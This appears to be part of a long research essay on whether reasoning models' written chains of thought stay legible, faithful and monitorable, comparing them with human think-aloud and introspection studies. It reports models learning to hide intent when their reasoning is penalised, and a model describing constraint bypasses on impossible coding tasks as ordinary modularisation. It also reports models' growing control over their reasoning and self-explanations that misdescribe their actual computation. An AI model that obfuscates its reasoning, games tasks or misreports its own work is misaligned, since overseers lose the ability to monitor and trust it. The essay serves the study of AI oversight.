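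Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers can account for all the drift. They reply that if a model wrote the usual wrong reasoning on a problem people usually get wrong, and then gave the right answer, it would have to be reading the words in a new way. That is true, but the model could also write a correct solution that few people would have found, which would be improbable as human writing but still readable.

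Their experiments are more informative about whether drift happens in practice. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning on the answers in some runs and imitation of worked solutions in others. To measure legibility, they showed three other small models part of each piece of reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer the writer would give. The Llama and Gemma models wrote reasoning that was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after imitation, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

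Sullivan and Koller think the difference lies in how much each model had to learn. Qwen could already reach the right answer about 61% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 79%, largely by teaching it to stop once it had answered. Llama went from about 8% to 23% and Gemma from 3% to 12%, so both had to find new ways of solving problems. Sullivan and Koller think the two models developed new ways of writing in the process. If they are right, drift would be worst on the new kinds of task that developers most want their models to master.

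However, Llama and Gemma remained poor at the task, and a reader may fail to guess an answer because the reasoning is muddled, even if no word has changed its meaning. Sullivan and Koller also found that copies of the same model trained in separate reinforcement-learning runs had trouble following each other's reasoning. They take this as a sign that each copy had drifted in its own direction, but muddled reasoning would produce the same result.

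### Illegible reasoning in larger models

Much larger models have produced stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in which the line "Ear illusions" appears shortly before an apparently ordinary remark about the final steps of some code. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early model trained by reinforcement learning, switched between English and Chinese as it reasoned. Its developers found that penalising this mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance. Bilingual people also switch languages, so this may not be a worrying kind of drift.

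*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, October 2025) found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote passages of apparent nonsense in the middle of otherwise valid reasoning. When Jose removed these passages, performance fell considerably. The study measured legibility with an AI judge that looked for semantically meaningless text, according to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026).

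The models did worse without the illegible parts, and Sullivan and Koller infer that the models can read this text even though it is nonsense to people. But deleting a passage also removes token positions that the model could have used for silent computation, and some recent models do better with meaningless filler. The deletion leaves gaps in the text too, and these alone may hurt performance. To show that the strange words carried information, an experimenter would have to replace them with other strange words of the same length and see whether performance still fell.

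Legibility also depends on the reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* criticises earlier work for relying on people or strong language models as judges, since developers may want to use a cheaper, weaker model as the monitor. A text can be coherent from one sentence to the next and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in.

A reader may understand every sentence without knowing which ones mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning contributed to its answer, then tested whether this could be predicted from the text. The prediction worked reasonably well for wrong answers but hardly at all for right ones. Premise 4 can therefore be true of a text even when a reader is largely mistaken about how the model solved the problem.

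The best recent evidence on a leading commercial model comes from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra, published in OpenAI's system card. Astra's reasoning is more compressed than GPT-5.6 Sol's or GPT-5.5's. The institute could generally understand it but found more phrases whose meaning was unclear, some of which would probably make sense with more context. The institute tested only single exchanges, but it has preliminary evidence that the reasoning may be harder to read later in long tasks.

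OpenAI noticed a subtler change on coding tasks that can't be completed honestly. Sol tended to say outright that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal code modularisation. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate. A monitor looking for garbled text would miss such a description because it misrepresents the workaround in ordinary English.

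### Pressure to be brief and pressure to look good

Developers pay for every token a model writes, so they have a reason to reward short reasoning. This might quickly erode the natural-language prior, since full English sentences use many words that a calculation doesn't need, but the evidence so far is mixed. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure: a hard limit, a target stated in the prompt, and a reward for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

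They tested faithfulness by asking whether the reasoning helped other models predict the trained model's answers to related questions. After training, it helped significantly less in 11 of 15 settings. The main cause was that the trained models had become less consistent, so no explanation could have predicted their answers as well as before. Before training, one model classified almost every patient with a diabetic glucose level as diabetic, and almost nobody else. After training, it also classified about half the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose as diabetic. Its reasoning still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor. In another setting, the reasoning became 65% shorter but slightly more useful for prediction.

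Monitors could mostly still detect from the text that a biasing suggestion had influenced an answer, except when the reasoning was very heavily compressed. The loss depended on how much a model's reasoning had shrunk from its own original length, so one model could write more than another and still be harder to monitor. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* even found that models became more likely to reveal their use of hints under a length penalty. Further training also seems able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), it recovered 56.3% of the average loss from compression while keeping 80.2% of the saving in tokens. Moderate pressure for brevity therefore looks less dangerous than many researchers feared. However, these experiments mostly measured what the text discloses, and a private shorthand might take much longer training to become established.

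Grading the reasoning itself has a worse record. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising bad thoughts taught models to hide their intent. They therefore suggested that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", forgoing whatever they could gain by optimising the reasoning text directly. They also found that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it exploiting flaws in coding tasks, which GPT-4o could hardly have done if o3-mini had not been writing in ordinary language.

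Training of this kind can produce fluent English that no longer matches what the model is doing, and that text would still score full marks on a measure of legibility. Keeping the reasoning away from the graders also requires care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an incident in which about 8% of the reasoning texts were exposed to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos. Similar mistakes affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research warns that later models could inherit obfuscated thinking if developers begin their training with reasoning from the affected models.

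### Rewording the reasoning

We can test Premise 4 by having another model rewrite the reasoning in different words with the same meaning. If the first model still reaches its answer, the answer didn't depend on the exact wording. If it doesn't, the model may have been relying on something a reader would not notice.

*Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* describes a large test of this kind at Anthropic in 2025. The experimenter took 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet reword them. The experimenter then trained one copy of the underlying base model to imitate the originals and another to imitate the reworded texts. The two copies had very similar accuracy on a standard set of competition problems. Copies trained to answer with no reasoning, or after counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, so the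 content of the text mattered.

In the discussion that followed, the experimenter put a rough limit on how much of the accuracy gain could have come from content hidden in the wording. Rewording the texts lowered accuracy by a little over one percentage point. If it disrupted only a fifth of any hidden code, the whole code could have added about five times as much, or roughly 7 points, while written reasoning as a whole added more than 50. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and the calculation assumes that damage to a code reduces its benefit in proportion. Still, hidden content would have to be very robust to rewording to account for most of the gain.

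Commenters also noted that the second copy was trained on reworded texts, so if the rewording changed each feature of the original in a consistent way, this copy could have learned a translated version of the same code. Rewording the text while a model reasons would avoid that problem, but a model can do badly on an unfamiliar layout even if the old one contained nothing hidden. In exploratory tests, performance fell when the model only had to divide its reasoning into blocks, before any rewording.

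Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turned rewording into a score that developers can track during training. They compare the probability of the model's answer after the original reasoning, $p_{\text{orig}}$, with its probability after a reworded version, $p_{\text{para}}$:

$$\mathrm{Para} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})}.$$

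A score near 0 means that rewording the reasoning made little difference, and a score near −1 means that it destroyed the answer. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in an artificial code, and report that their scores could distinguish it from models whose reasoning was rationalisation or irrelevant filler. This matters because removing coded text lowers accuracy, so the text passes the usual test of necessity.

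The score can make a confident model look badly affected by a trivial change. If rewording lowers the probability of an answer from 99% to 95%, the score is −0.67, whereas a fall from 50% to 46% gives only −0.06. Liu and colleagues compare each model's scores with those of a healthy baseline, which should help if the model and the baseline are about equally confident.

No version of the test would catch the model that calls the red ball "green". If it writes that the green ball is under cup 2, a faithful rewording says that cup 2 hides the green ball, and the model still takes "green" to mean the red ball. Rewording tests whether the model depends on the form of the text, but it can't establish that the words refer to what a reader thinks they do. The Anthropic experimenter conceded this and guessed that such codes were about as rare as those that depend on form. To find one, a monitor would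 have to compare the text with something outside it, such as the actual position of the balls.

### Control over written reasoning

A model might also change its reasoning on purpose, but until recently models were bad at this. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that pair an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to reason. In one task, the model must solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions only 5% of the time, although models are much better at following them in their final answers.

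OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% overall at following instructions about how to reason. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control. Control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning, dropping more than tenfold over the training of one open model. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but admitted that nobody understood why it was so low or whether it would stay that way.

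It did not stay that way. Control is easier over a short text, so OpenAI compares models on reasoning of similar length. Between 750 and 1,250 tokens, the share of texts that followed the instruction was:

| Model | Successful control |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump in its own test, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, though control weakened considerably over longer stretches. These tests measure whether a model obeys a stated instruction, not whether it would mislead a monitor unprompted. But the earlier reassurance rested on the same tests, so it no longer applies to Astra.

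A model may be able to control the style and content of what it writes without being able to hide reasoning in it. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It described sunlight on a wooden desk, then gave the right answer. The question asked for the name of an official, which a model can recall, so the description need not have contained any reasoning. OpenAI also set Astra mathematics problems to solve in secret. These required between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of written working, and Astra showed no sign of being able to hide that working inside unrelated text. Premise 4 therefore held in the most direct test of it on a leading model, though only for one kind of problem.

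Pachocki nonetheless writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing", and two of the three factors he listed after Astra's release concern premise 4. One is that messages now mix with reasoning, so supervising the messages can also pressure the reasoning to look good, even though developers meant to leave it alone. The other is models' growing ability to manipulate their own reasoning, which is consistent with the jump in control.

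Pachocki's third factor, better pretraining, weakens the guarantee that the model needs to write its reasoning down, and readable text would not make up for that. He hopes to improve matters by studying how different training objectives interact, and by using monitors with direct access to the network's internal states alongside reading the reasoning. Such a monitor could in principle check whether the model still uses "red" to mean red, which reading the text cannot establish.

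## Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards in people

A model's written reasoning deserves more trust than its after-the-fact report only if the report is less closely tied to the computation. Psychologists have argued about the corresponding claim for people since the 1970s. Many came to distinguish between speaking thoughts as they occur and explaining them later, which looks a lot like the distinction between written reasoning and reports. But they trust thinking aloud for a different reason, which doesn't apply to models.

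### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) presents the classic evidence against trusting people's explanations of their own choices. In one study, 52 passersby looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

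Nisbett and Wilson argue that people in this situation explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, using theories of behaviour shared within their culture, rather than by remembering how they decided. A stocking's weave seems a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. On this account, explanations are right when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

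If that is how explanations arise, outsiders should be able to guess them. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgment of an applicant. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the real effects and with the outsiders' guesses.

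| Judgement | Reports and real effects | Reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers accurately described what had influenced their view of the applicant's intelligence, but the outsiders did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. That seems the right standard, though these figures compare group averages for only five facts, so individual readers may have agreed with the outsiders much less closely.

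Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and position may have decided close choices without being the main reason for any of them. They also accept that people might report their reasons more accurately if an experimenter interrupted them mid-decision.

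*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, objects that the study tested the wrong thing by asking shoppers what caused their decision, when introspection concerns the deciding itself. A shopper might know that she compared the fabrics and that the last pair felt smoothest, without knowing why it felt that way. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know the cause. Qwen3-8B's reasoning about thyroid patients also left out a cause, the influence of the patient's sex.

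### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study is also limited because its four-to-one preference shows that position influenced many shoppers, but not which ones, so no individual shopper's explanation is known to be false. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Hall, Johansson and colleagues complain that nobody had built a research programme on Nisbett and Wilson's article, and present their method, choice blindness, as a remedy.

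In the original experiment, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13%. Counting those who said in a later interview that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. Even when the faces looked quite different and people could take as long as they liked, they noticed at most 27% of switches at the time.

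Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some explanations could only have been about the substituted face. For example, one man who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Other explanations still described the original choice, as when a participant mentioned a smile although the woman in the photograph now in front of them was solemn.

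So an explanation can be specific and confident yet unconnected to the decision, and a listener can't tell by how it sounds. This doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons, because the experimenters had given participants false evidence about what they had chosen, and people have little reason to suspect a photograph of changing in their hands. Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that invention is the norm, but call this a radical reading of their results.

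### Saying what is already in mind

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought psychologists were lumping together very different kinds of report. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) starts from the idea that short-term memory holds only a few items at a time, perhaps four. People can report an item while it is in short-term memory, but they have to retrieve anything else from long-term memory or infer it.

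They distinguish three levels of verbalisation (unrelated to the four levels of necessity for written reasoning). Take someone who is multiplying 17 by 45 in their head:

- At Level 1, they say aloud what they are already thinking in words, such as "carry three" or "three hundred and fifteen".
- At Level 2, they put something non-verbal into words. A person who pictures the digits in columns has to describe the picture.
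- At Level 3, they have to select, infer or explain. If an experimenter asks why they started with the seven, the answer may never have been in short-term memory, so they have to produce new thoughts to give one.

Ericsson and Simon predict that Level 1 leaves thinking unchanged, that Level 2 may slow it down, and that Level 3 can alter it. In one study they review, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell pairs of letters apart. They solved as many problems as 20 people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. In another, experimenters told people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. These people found shorter solutions, presumably because justifying each move made them plan.

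Thinking aloud still leaves a lot out. Recognising a face or recalling that three and four make seven puts only the result into short-term memory, and with practice so do longer procedures. An expert may therefore be able to report less than a beginner. Ericsson and Simon endorse the psychologist Karl Duncker's earlier view that a think-aloud record is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it omits. Premise 5 of the necessity argument is similarly limited.

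They reply to Nisbett and Wilson that most of the experiments required people to report information they never had. If an effect appears only when one group is compared with another, people in either group can't remember it, because they never made the comparison. Other questions came too late, or were about how people would have reacted to something they had not seen. People answered anyway, but they had to guess.

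The two sides also interpret a 1931 experiment by Maier differently. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he brushed against one cord as if by accident and set it swinging. Most then quickly thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even this minority remembered the hint's effect, because participants who also saw a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the real hint. Those who left it out had experienced the idea as arriving all at once, so they may have had no intermediate step to report.

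Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than it first appears. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own sensations, plans and focus of attention, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon reply that these are exactly the contents of short-term memory. Neither pair claims that people can directly observe the process that turns one intermediate result into the next.

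### Does speaking change the thinking?

If thinking aloud merely voices what is already in mind, it should not change how well people perform. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies. According to a later review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found that people who only voiced their current thoughts did about as well as people who worked in silence. People asked to do more, such as explain their thoughts, did better than the silent group.

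The review adds that the effect of thinking aloud may depend on the task, and an earlier experiment shows how an average could hide this. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on choosing the better of two gambles and lowered it by 14 points on adding three three-digit numbers mentally. It had no significant effect on anagrams or visual puzzles, or on average across the four tasks.

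Ericsson and Simon can explain the result for addition, since they warned in *Protocol Analysis* (1984) that speaking could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory. The result for the gambles is harder to explain, because that task met the conditions under which they expected speaking to be harmless. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how speaking affects each task and not rely on theory. They also asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after solving a problem, and found substantial forgetting or fabrication in all four tasks.

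Even a perfect null result would show only that speaking doesn't disturb performance, not that what people say is accurate. Russo and colleagues consider accuracy almost impossible to test without a second, simultaneous record of the thinking, and for most tasks no good one exists. Their second record was eye movements, which are much less detailed than speech.

### Where the comparison with models holds and fails

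The comparison between people and models works best for after-the-fact reports. A person explaining a choice and a model explaining an answer can both give a plausible account without consulting any record of what happened. Models have probably also learned the shared theories that Nisbett and Wilson describe, because they learn from text full of people explaining themselves. Experiments on models' own explanations are needed to find out how often they rely on these theories.

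Human short-term memory fades within seconds, which is one reason to distrust people's late reports of their thinking. This reason doesn't apply to models, because a transformer's stored hidden states stay unchanged for as long as the text remains in use. However, nothing forces the model to use those states in its report.

People usually don't need to think aloud in order to reason, whereas a model working on a hard task uses its written reasoning as working memory. A person doing arithmetic has "carry three" in memory whether or not they say it, and the next step draws on that memory. Their speech is therefore usually a by-product of their reasoning, as a model's account of its silent reasoning is. Psychologists trust thinking aloud because it is so close to working memory in time and form.

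When people do equally well in silence, psychologists are reassured that speaking has not distorted their thinking. The same result in a model removes the necessity guarantee, because it shows that the model can do the task without writing its reasoning down. The meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues therefore does not support the claim that written reasoning is trustworthy because the model needs it.

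Written long multiplication is a closer human parallel. Someone who multiplies 4,827 by 6,395 on paper writes down four partial products and adds them. Most people can't keep all four in their heads, so they have to read them back from the page. If somebody secretly changes the second from 434,430 to 434,930, the answer comes out as 30,869,165, which is 500 too high. When researchers changed a carry in a small model's written multiplication, the error passed into its answer in the same way.

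Working on paper also has the same limits as a model's text. It doesn't show how a person does the steps they can do in their head, so it might record that seven eights are 56 but not how they recalled it. Someone trained in mental arithmetic may not need paper at all, just as GPT-5.5 can multiply four-digit numbers silently. And a pupil who copied a neighbour's answer can fill in flawless working afterwards. The finished page would look the same as if the pupil had used the working to get the answer, so a teacher who wanted to know whether the pupil had needed it would have to set a new problem and watch.

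## How well models report their silent reasoning

A model can explain an answer it has already given without using any record of how it reached that answer. It can reread the prompt and the answer, draw on what it learned from its training text about how people usually solve such problems and justify their answers, and solve the problem again while it writes. An outsider could do all of this too, so none of it is self-knowledge by the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set for people. The model's only advantage over an outsider is whatever remains of the original hidden states, and how much remains depends on the model's design.

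### What survives until the report

An ordinary transformer keeps nearly all its hidden states in its store, so a report can still draw on them.

Coconut's silent steps stay in place too. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), the paper that introduced the method, gives the model's input during silent reasoning as

$$E_t = [e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}].$$

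The $e(x)$ terms are the vectors for the words of the question, and the $h$ terms are the hidden states, called continuous thoughts, that the model has fed back to itself so far. Each thought has its own place in the sequence, as a word would, and later thoughts don't overwrite it. The model could therefore draw on all of them when it writes a report afterwards, unless the software running it deletes them once the model has answered. The same should be true of the full-bandwidth transformer, where each fused vector also has its own place in the sequence.

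It is less clear what a model could truthfully say about these thoughts. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, call them "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". They trained small GPT-2 models with Coconut and with CODI, a method that compresses written reasoning into continuous thoughts, and then removed the thoughts at test time. They also tested a version of Coconut whose training stages came in a partly mixed order.

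| Model | Following links in a graph, with and without thoughts | School arithmetic, with and without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Coconut, mixed order | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

Coconut and CODI did not need their thoughts to solve the graph problems. Unneeded thoughts could still influence an answer, so Aswal and colleagues copied the thoughts from one problem into a run on another. The copied thoughts did not push the models toward the first problem's answer. If one of these models had said that its thoughts had led it to the answer, it would have been wrong, even if it had read them accurately. In arithmetic, the thoughts clearly mattered, but for the mixed-order model they did more harm than good.

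Even where the thoughts matter, a numbered list of steps may misdescribe them. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) altered one step of a model's reasoning at a time and measured the effect on each later step. In written reasoning, a step mostly influenced the one right after it. In Coconut and CODI, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it often ran directly from an early thought to the last. A model could therefore have computed every step it lists and still be wrong about how each led to the next. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tracked latent models through training and found that once their reasoning became fully latent, their answers stopped responding correctly to changes in the required steps. This suggests that a model may not depend on the steps a textbook would list.

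Looped models can lose more of their earlier states. Ouro, a family of looped models from 2025, runs all its layers four times for each token, and each loop normally needs its own store of earlier states. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the model needed all four stores for the prompt, but only the last loop's store for text it generated. Keeping just that store for generated text saved memory and lowered accuracy from 78.92% to 78.85% on school mathematics, and from 82.4% to 80.4% on harder problems. With the first loop's store alone, accuracy fell to 18.73% and 8.43%.

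A company that runs Ouro this way discards the states from the early loops on every token the model writes. If the model answers a question with a single word, the loops that produced the word ran on the last token of the prompt, so their states are kept. If it writes a page first, most of the early-loop states for that page are gone. Discarding them also lets information pass from later loops to earlier ones, because the first loop on each new token now reads states that earlier tokens reached only in their last loop. The model could process those states further when it reports on its reasoning, but the chain of silent reasoning would no longer end at every token, which was the main reassurance about looping.

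The last loop alone doesn't show which ideas grew or faded over the earlier ones. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used a method that estimates which words a hidden state is pushing the model towards. They asked Ouro what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and it correctly answered the Italian lira. Signs of "euro", which Ouro never wrote, peaked in the second loop at 259 places in the network and then fell to 188. Signs of "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four loops.

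Huginn, the looped model that feeds its encoded input back in on every round, retains even less of its earlier computation. It constantly recomputes its state from the input, and traces of earlier content last for about two rounds. An intermediate result can remain readable through all 16 rounds, but when Wang and Reid cut off the input halfway through, the result was lost within one round. When they swapped in the input from a different question, Huginn answered the new question every time, even if only the last few rounds had received it. A report based on the final state could therefore describe only the end of the process.

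### Adding 36 and 59

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published the best-known comparison between a model's account of its reasoning and its traced computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They then traced which of the model's features (patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable) contributed to the answer.

The model had worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and got a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

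When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The arithmetic is correct, and schools teach this method, so it will have appeared many times in Claude's training text. The real computation also combined the 6 and the 9, but the trace showed no carrying from one column to the next.

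The researchers had traced the exact prompt that came before the question, so the mismatch didn't arise from comparing two different runs. They also had causal evidence that the last-digit features affect the model's output. The same features were active when the model predicted the year of a journal citation, which required adding a volume number ending in 6 to a year ending in 9. Replacing them with the features for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

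Checking Claude's answer, or the arithmetic in its report, would not have shown that the report was false. A model that really did add column by column would presumably have given the same explanation, and so would someone who had never looked inside either model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls a self-description grounded only if it would have been different had the internal state been different. Nothing suggests that Claude's explanation was grounded in this sense. The Anthropic researchers think the explanation didn't match how Claude added because a model learns to add and to explain addition through separate processes. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which describe how people add.

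We can't tell from one example how often such reports are false. The trace was also only a partial account of the model's computation, and someone who asks "how did you get that?" may be asking for proof that the answer is right, in which case the schoolbook method is a good reply. Still, Claude is probably not the only model that adds differently from how it would say it does. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* found that Llama 3.1 8B adds by manipulating circular representations of numbers, rather like moving a hand around a clock face.

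### Planting a thought

Researchers usually can't check a model's report of its silent reasoning because they don't know what its hidden states contain. In work first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Lindsey addressed this by adding a known concept to the hidden states. To get a vector for the concept of dust, for example, he recorded a model's hidden states on the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted their average on the same request with other words in place of "dust". He then added this vector to the model's hidden states during a conversation in which he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and asked whether it noticed one.

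To succeed, the model had to say it noticed an injected thought before naming the concept, and then name it correctly. The order matters because a model could otherwise infer the concept from what it had already written. With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one.

Lindsey ruled out two simpler explanations for these reports. Injecting a concept did not make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so the reports did not come from a general bias toward yes. To test whether the model claimed to notice a thought only because this gave it a chance to mention the injected concept, Lindsey also tried a prompt that invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing. The model still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

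Some failures were odd. When "ocean" was injected, one response denied any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Even the successful responses may be partly made up. When a model says that an injected thought feels "overly intense", researchers can confirm from the experiment that there was a thought and what it was about, but not how it felt.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an after-the-fact report, because the experimenter asks the model about a word already in its reply. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. But if the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states that preceded the word, the model accepted the word as its own. The conversation was the same in both cases, so the model's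 answer must have depended on its earlier hidden states. This is good evidence that a later answer can draw on the store. It also shows that such an answer can be wrong, since the model claimed a word the experimenter had inserted, much as people in the choice blindness experiments explained choices they had not made.

### Noticing without knowing what

A report on reasoning has to say what the reasoning was. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), Lederman and Mahowald argue that models are much worse at identifying the content of an unusual internal state than at noticing that something is unusual. They repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Qwen noticed 53.9% of injections but correctly identified the concept in only 13.9%. For Llama, the figures were 31.7% and 12.9%. These figures count only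 responses that made sense and come from the best layer for each measure. Neither model raised a false alarm in a few dozen trials without an injection.

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. A model that could partly make out the injected concept should often guess something related, such as "law" for "justice". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess what it was, which resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

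Two further experiments distinguished detecting an injection from identifying the injected word. When the model's own earlier reply contained the word, identification improved much more than detection. At one layer of Qwen, correct identifications rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, whereas detection rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its response, correct identifications dropped sharply. Some of the correct identifications may therefore have occurred because the injection was still pushing the model towards the word as it wrote. This influence is absent when a model reports on real silent reasoning, which has ended by the time it writes the report.

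Models' ability to notice injected thoughts may also be less impressive than it looks. With one injection setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real, because at some layers Qwen answered yes more often when asked about an injection into itself than when asked any of the other questions.

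Other work is more favourable to the models. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection and no false alarms across varied prompts. They report that the ability comes mainly from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey likewise found no net success in models without post-training. *Latent Introspection* found a model that denied injections in its output while its middle layers showed clear signs of detecting them. The last layers weakened the signal before it reached the text. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

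That study also measured how much the model's guesses revealed about which of nine concepts it had received. The amount rose from 0.62 to 1.05 bits, out of a maximum of $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. This suggests that a model has some access to the content and doesn't only detect that something is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald object that the setup can't clearly distinguish recognising a concept from being more likely to say it. The disagreement is unresolved, but a score of about a third of the maximum would be partial access on either view.

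The effect of the prompt makes a model's reports harder to rely on. With the same injection, the same model can seem to detect almost nothing or a fair amount, depending on the information in the question. When it denies detecting anything, the reason may be the way someone asked or a habit from post-training, not a lack of information.

### Learning to predict and explain oneself

In an older experiment that didn't use injections, Felix Binder and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. According to Lederman and Mahowald's summary, it can, even when the second model has trained on examples of the first one's behaviour. This result meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard.

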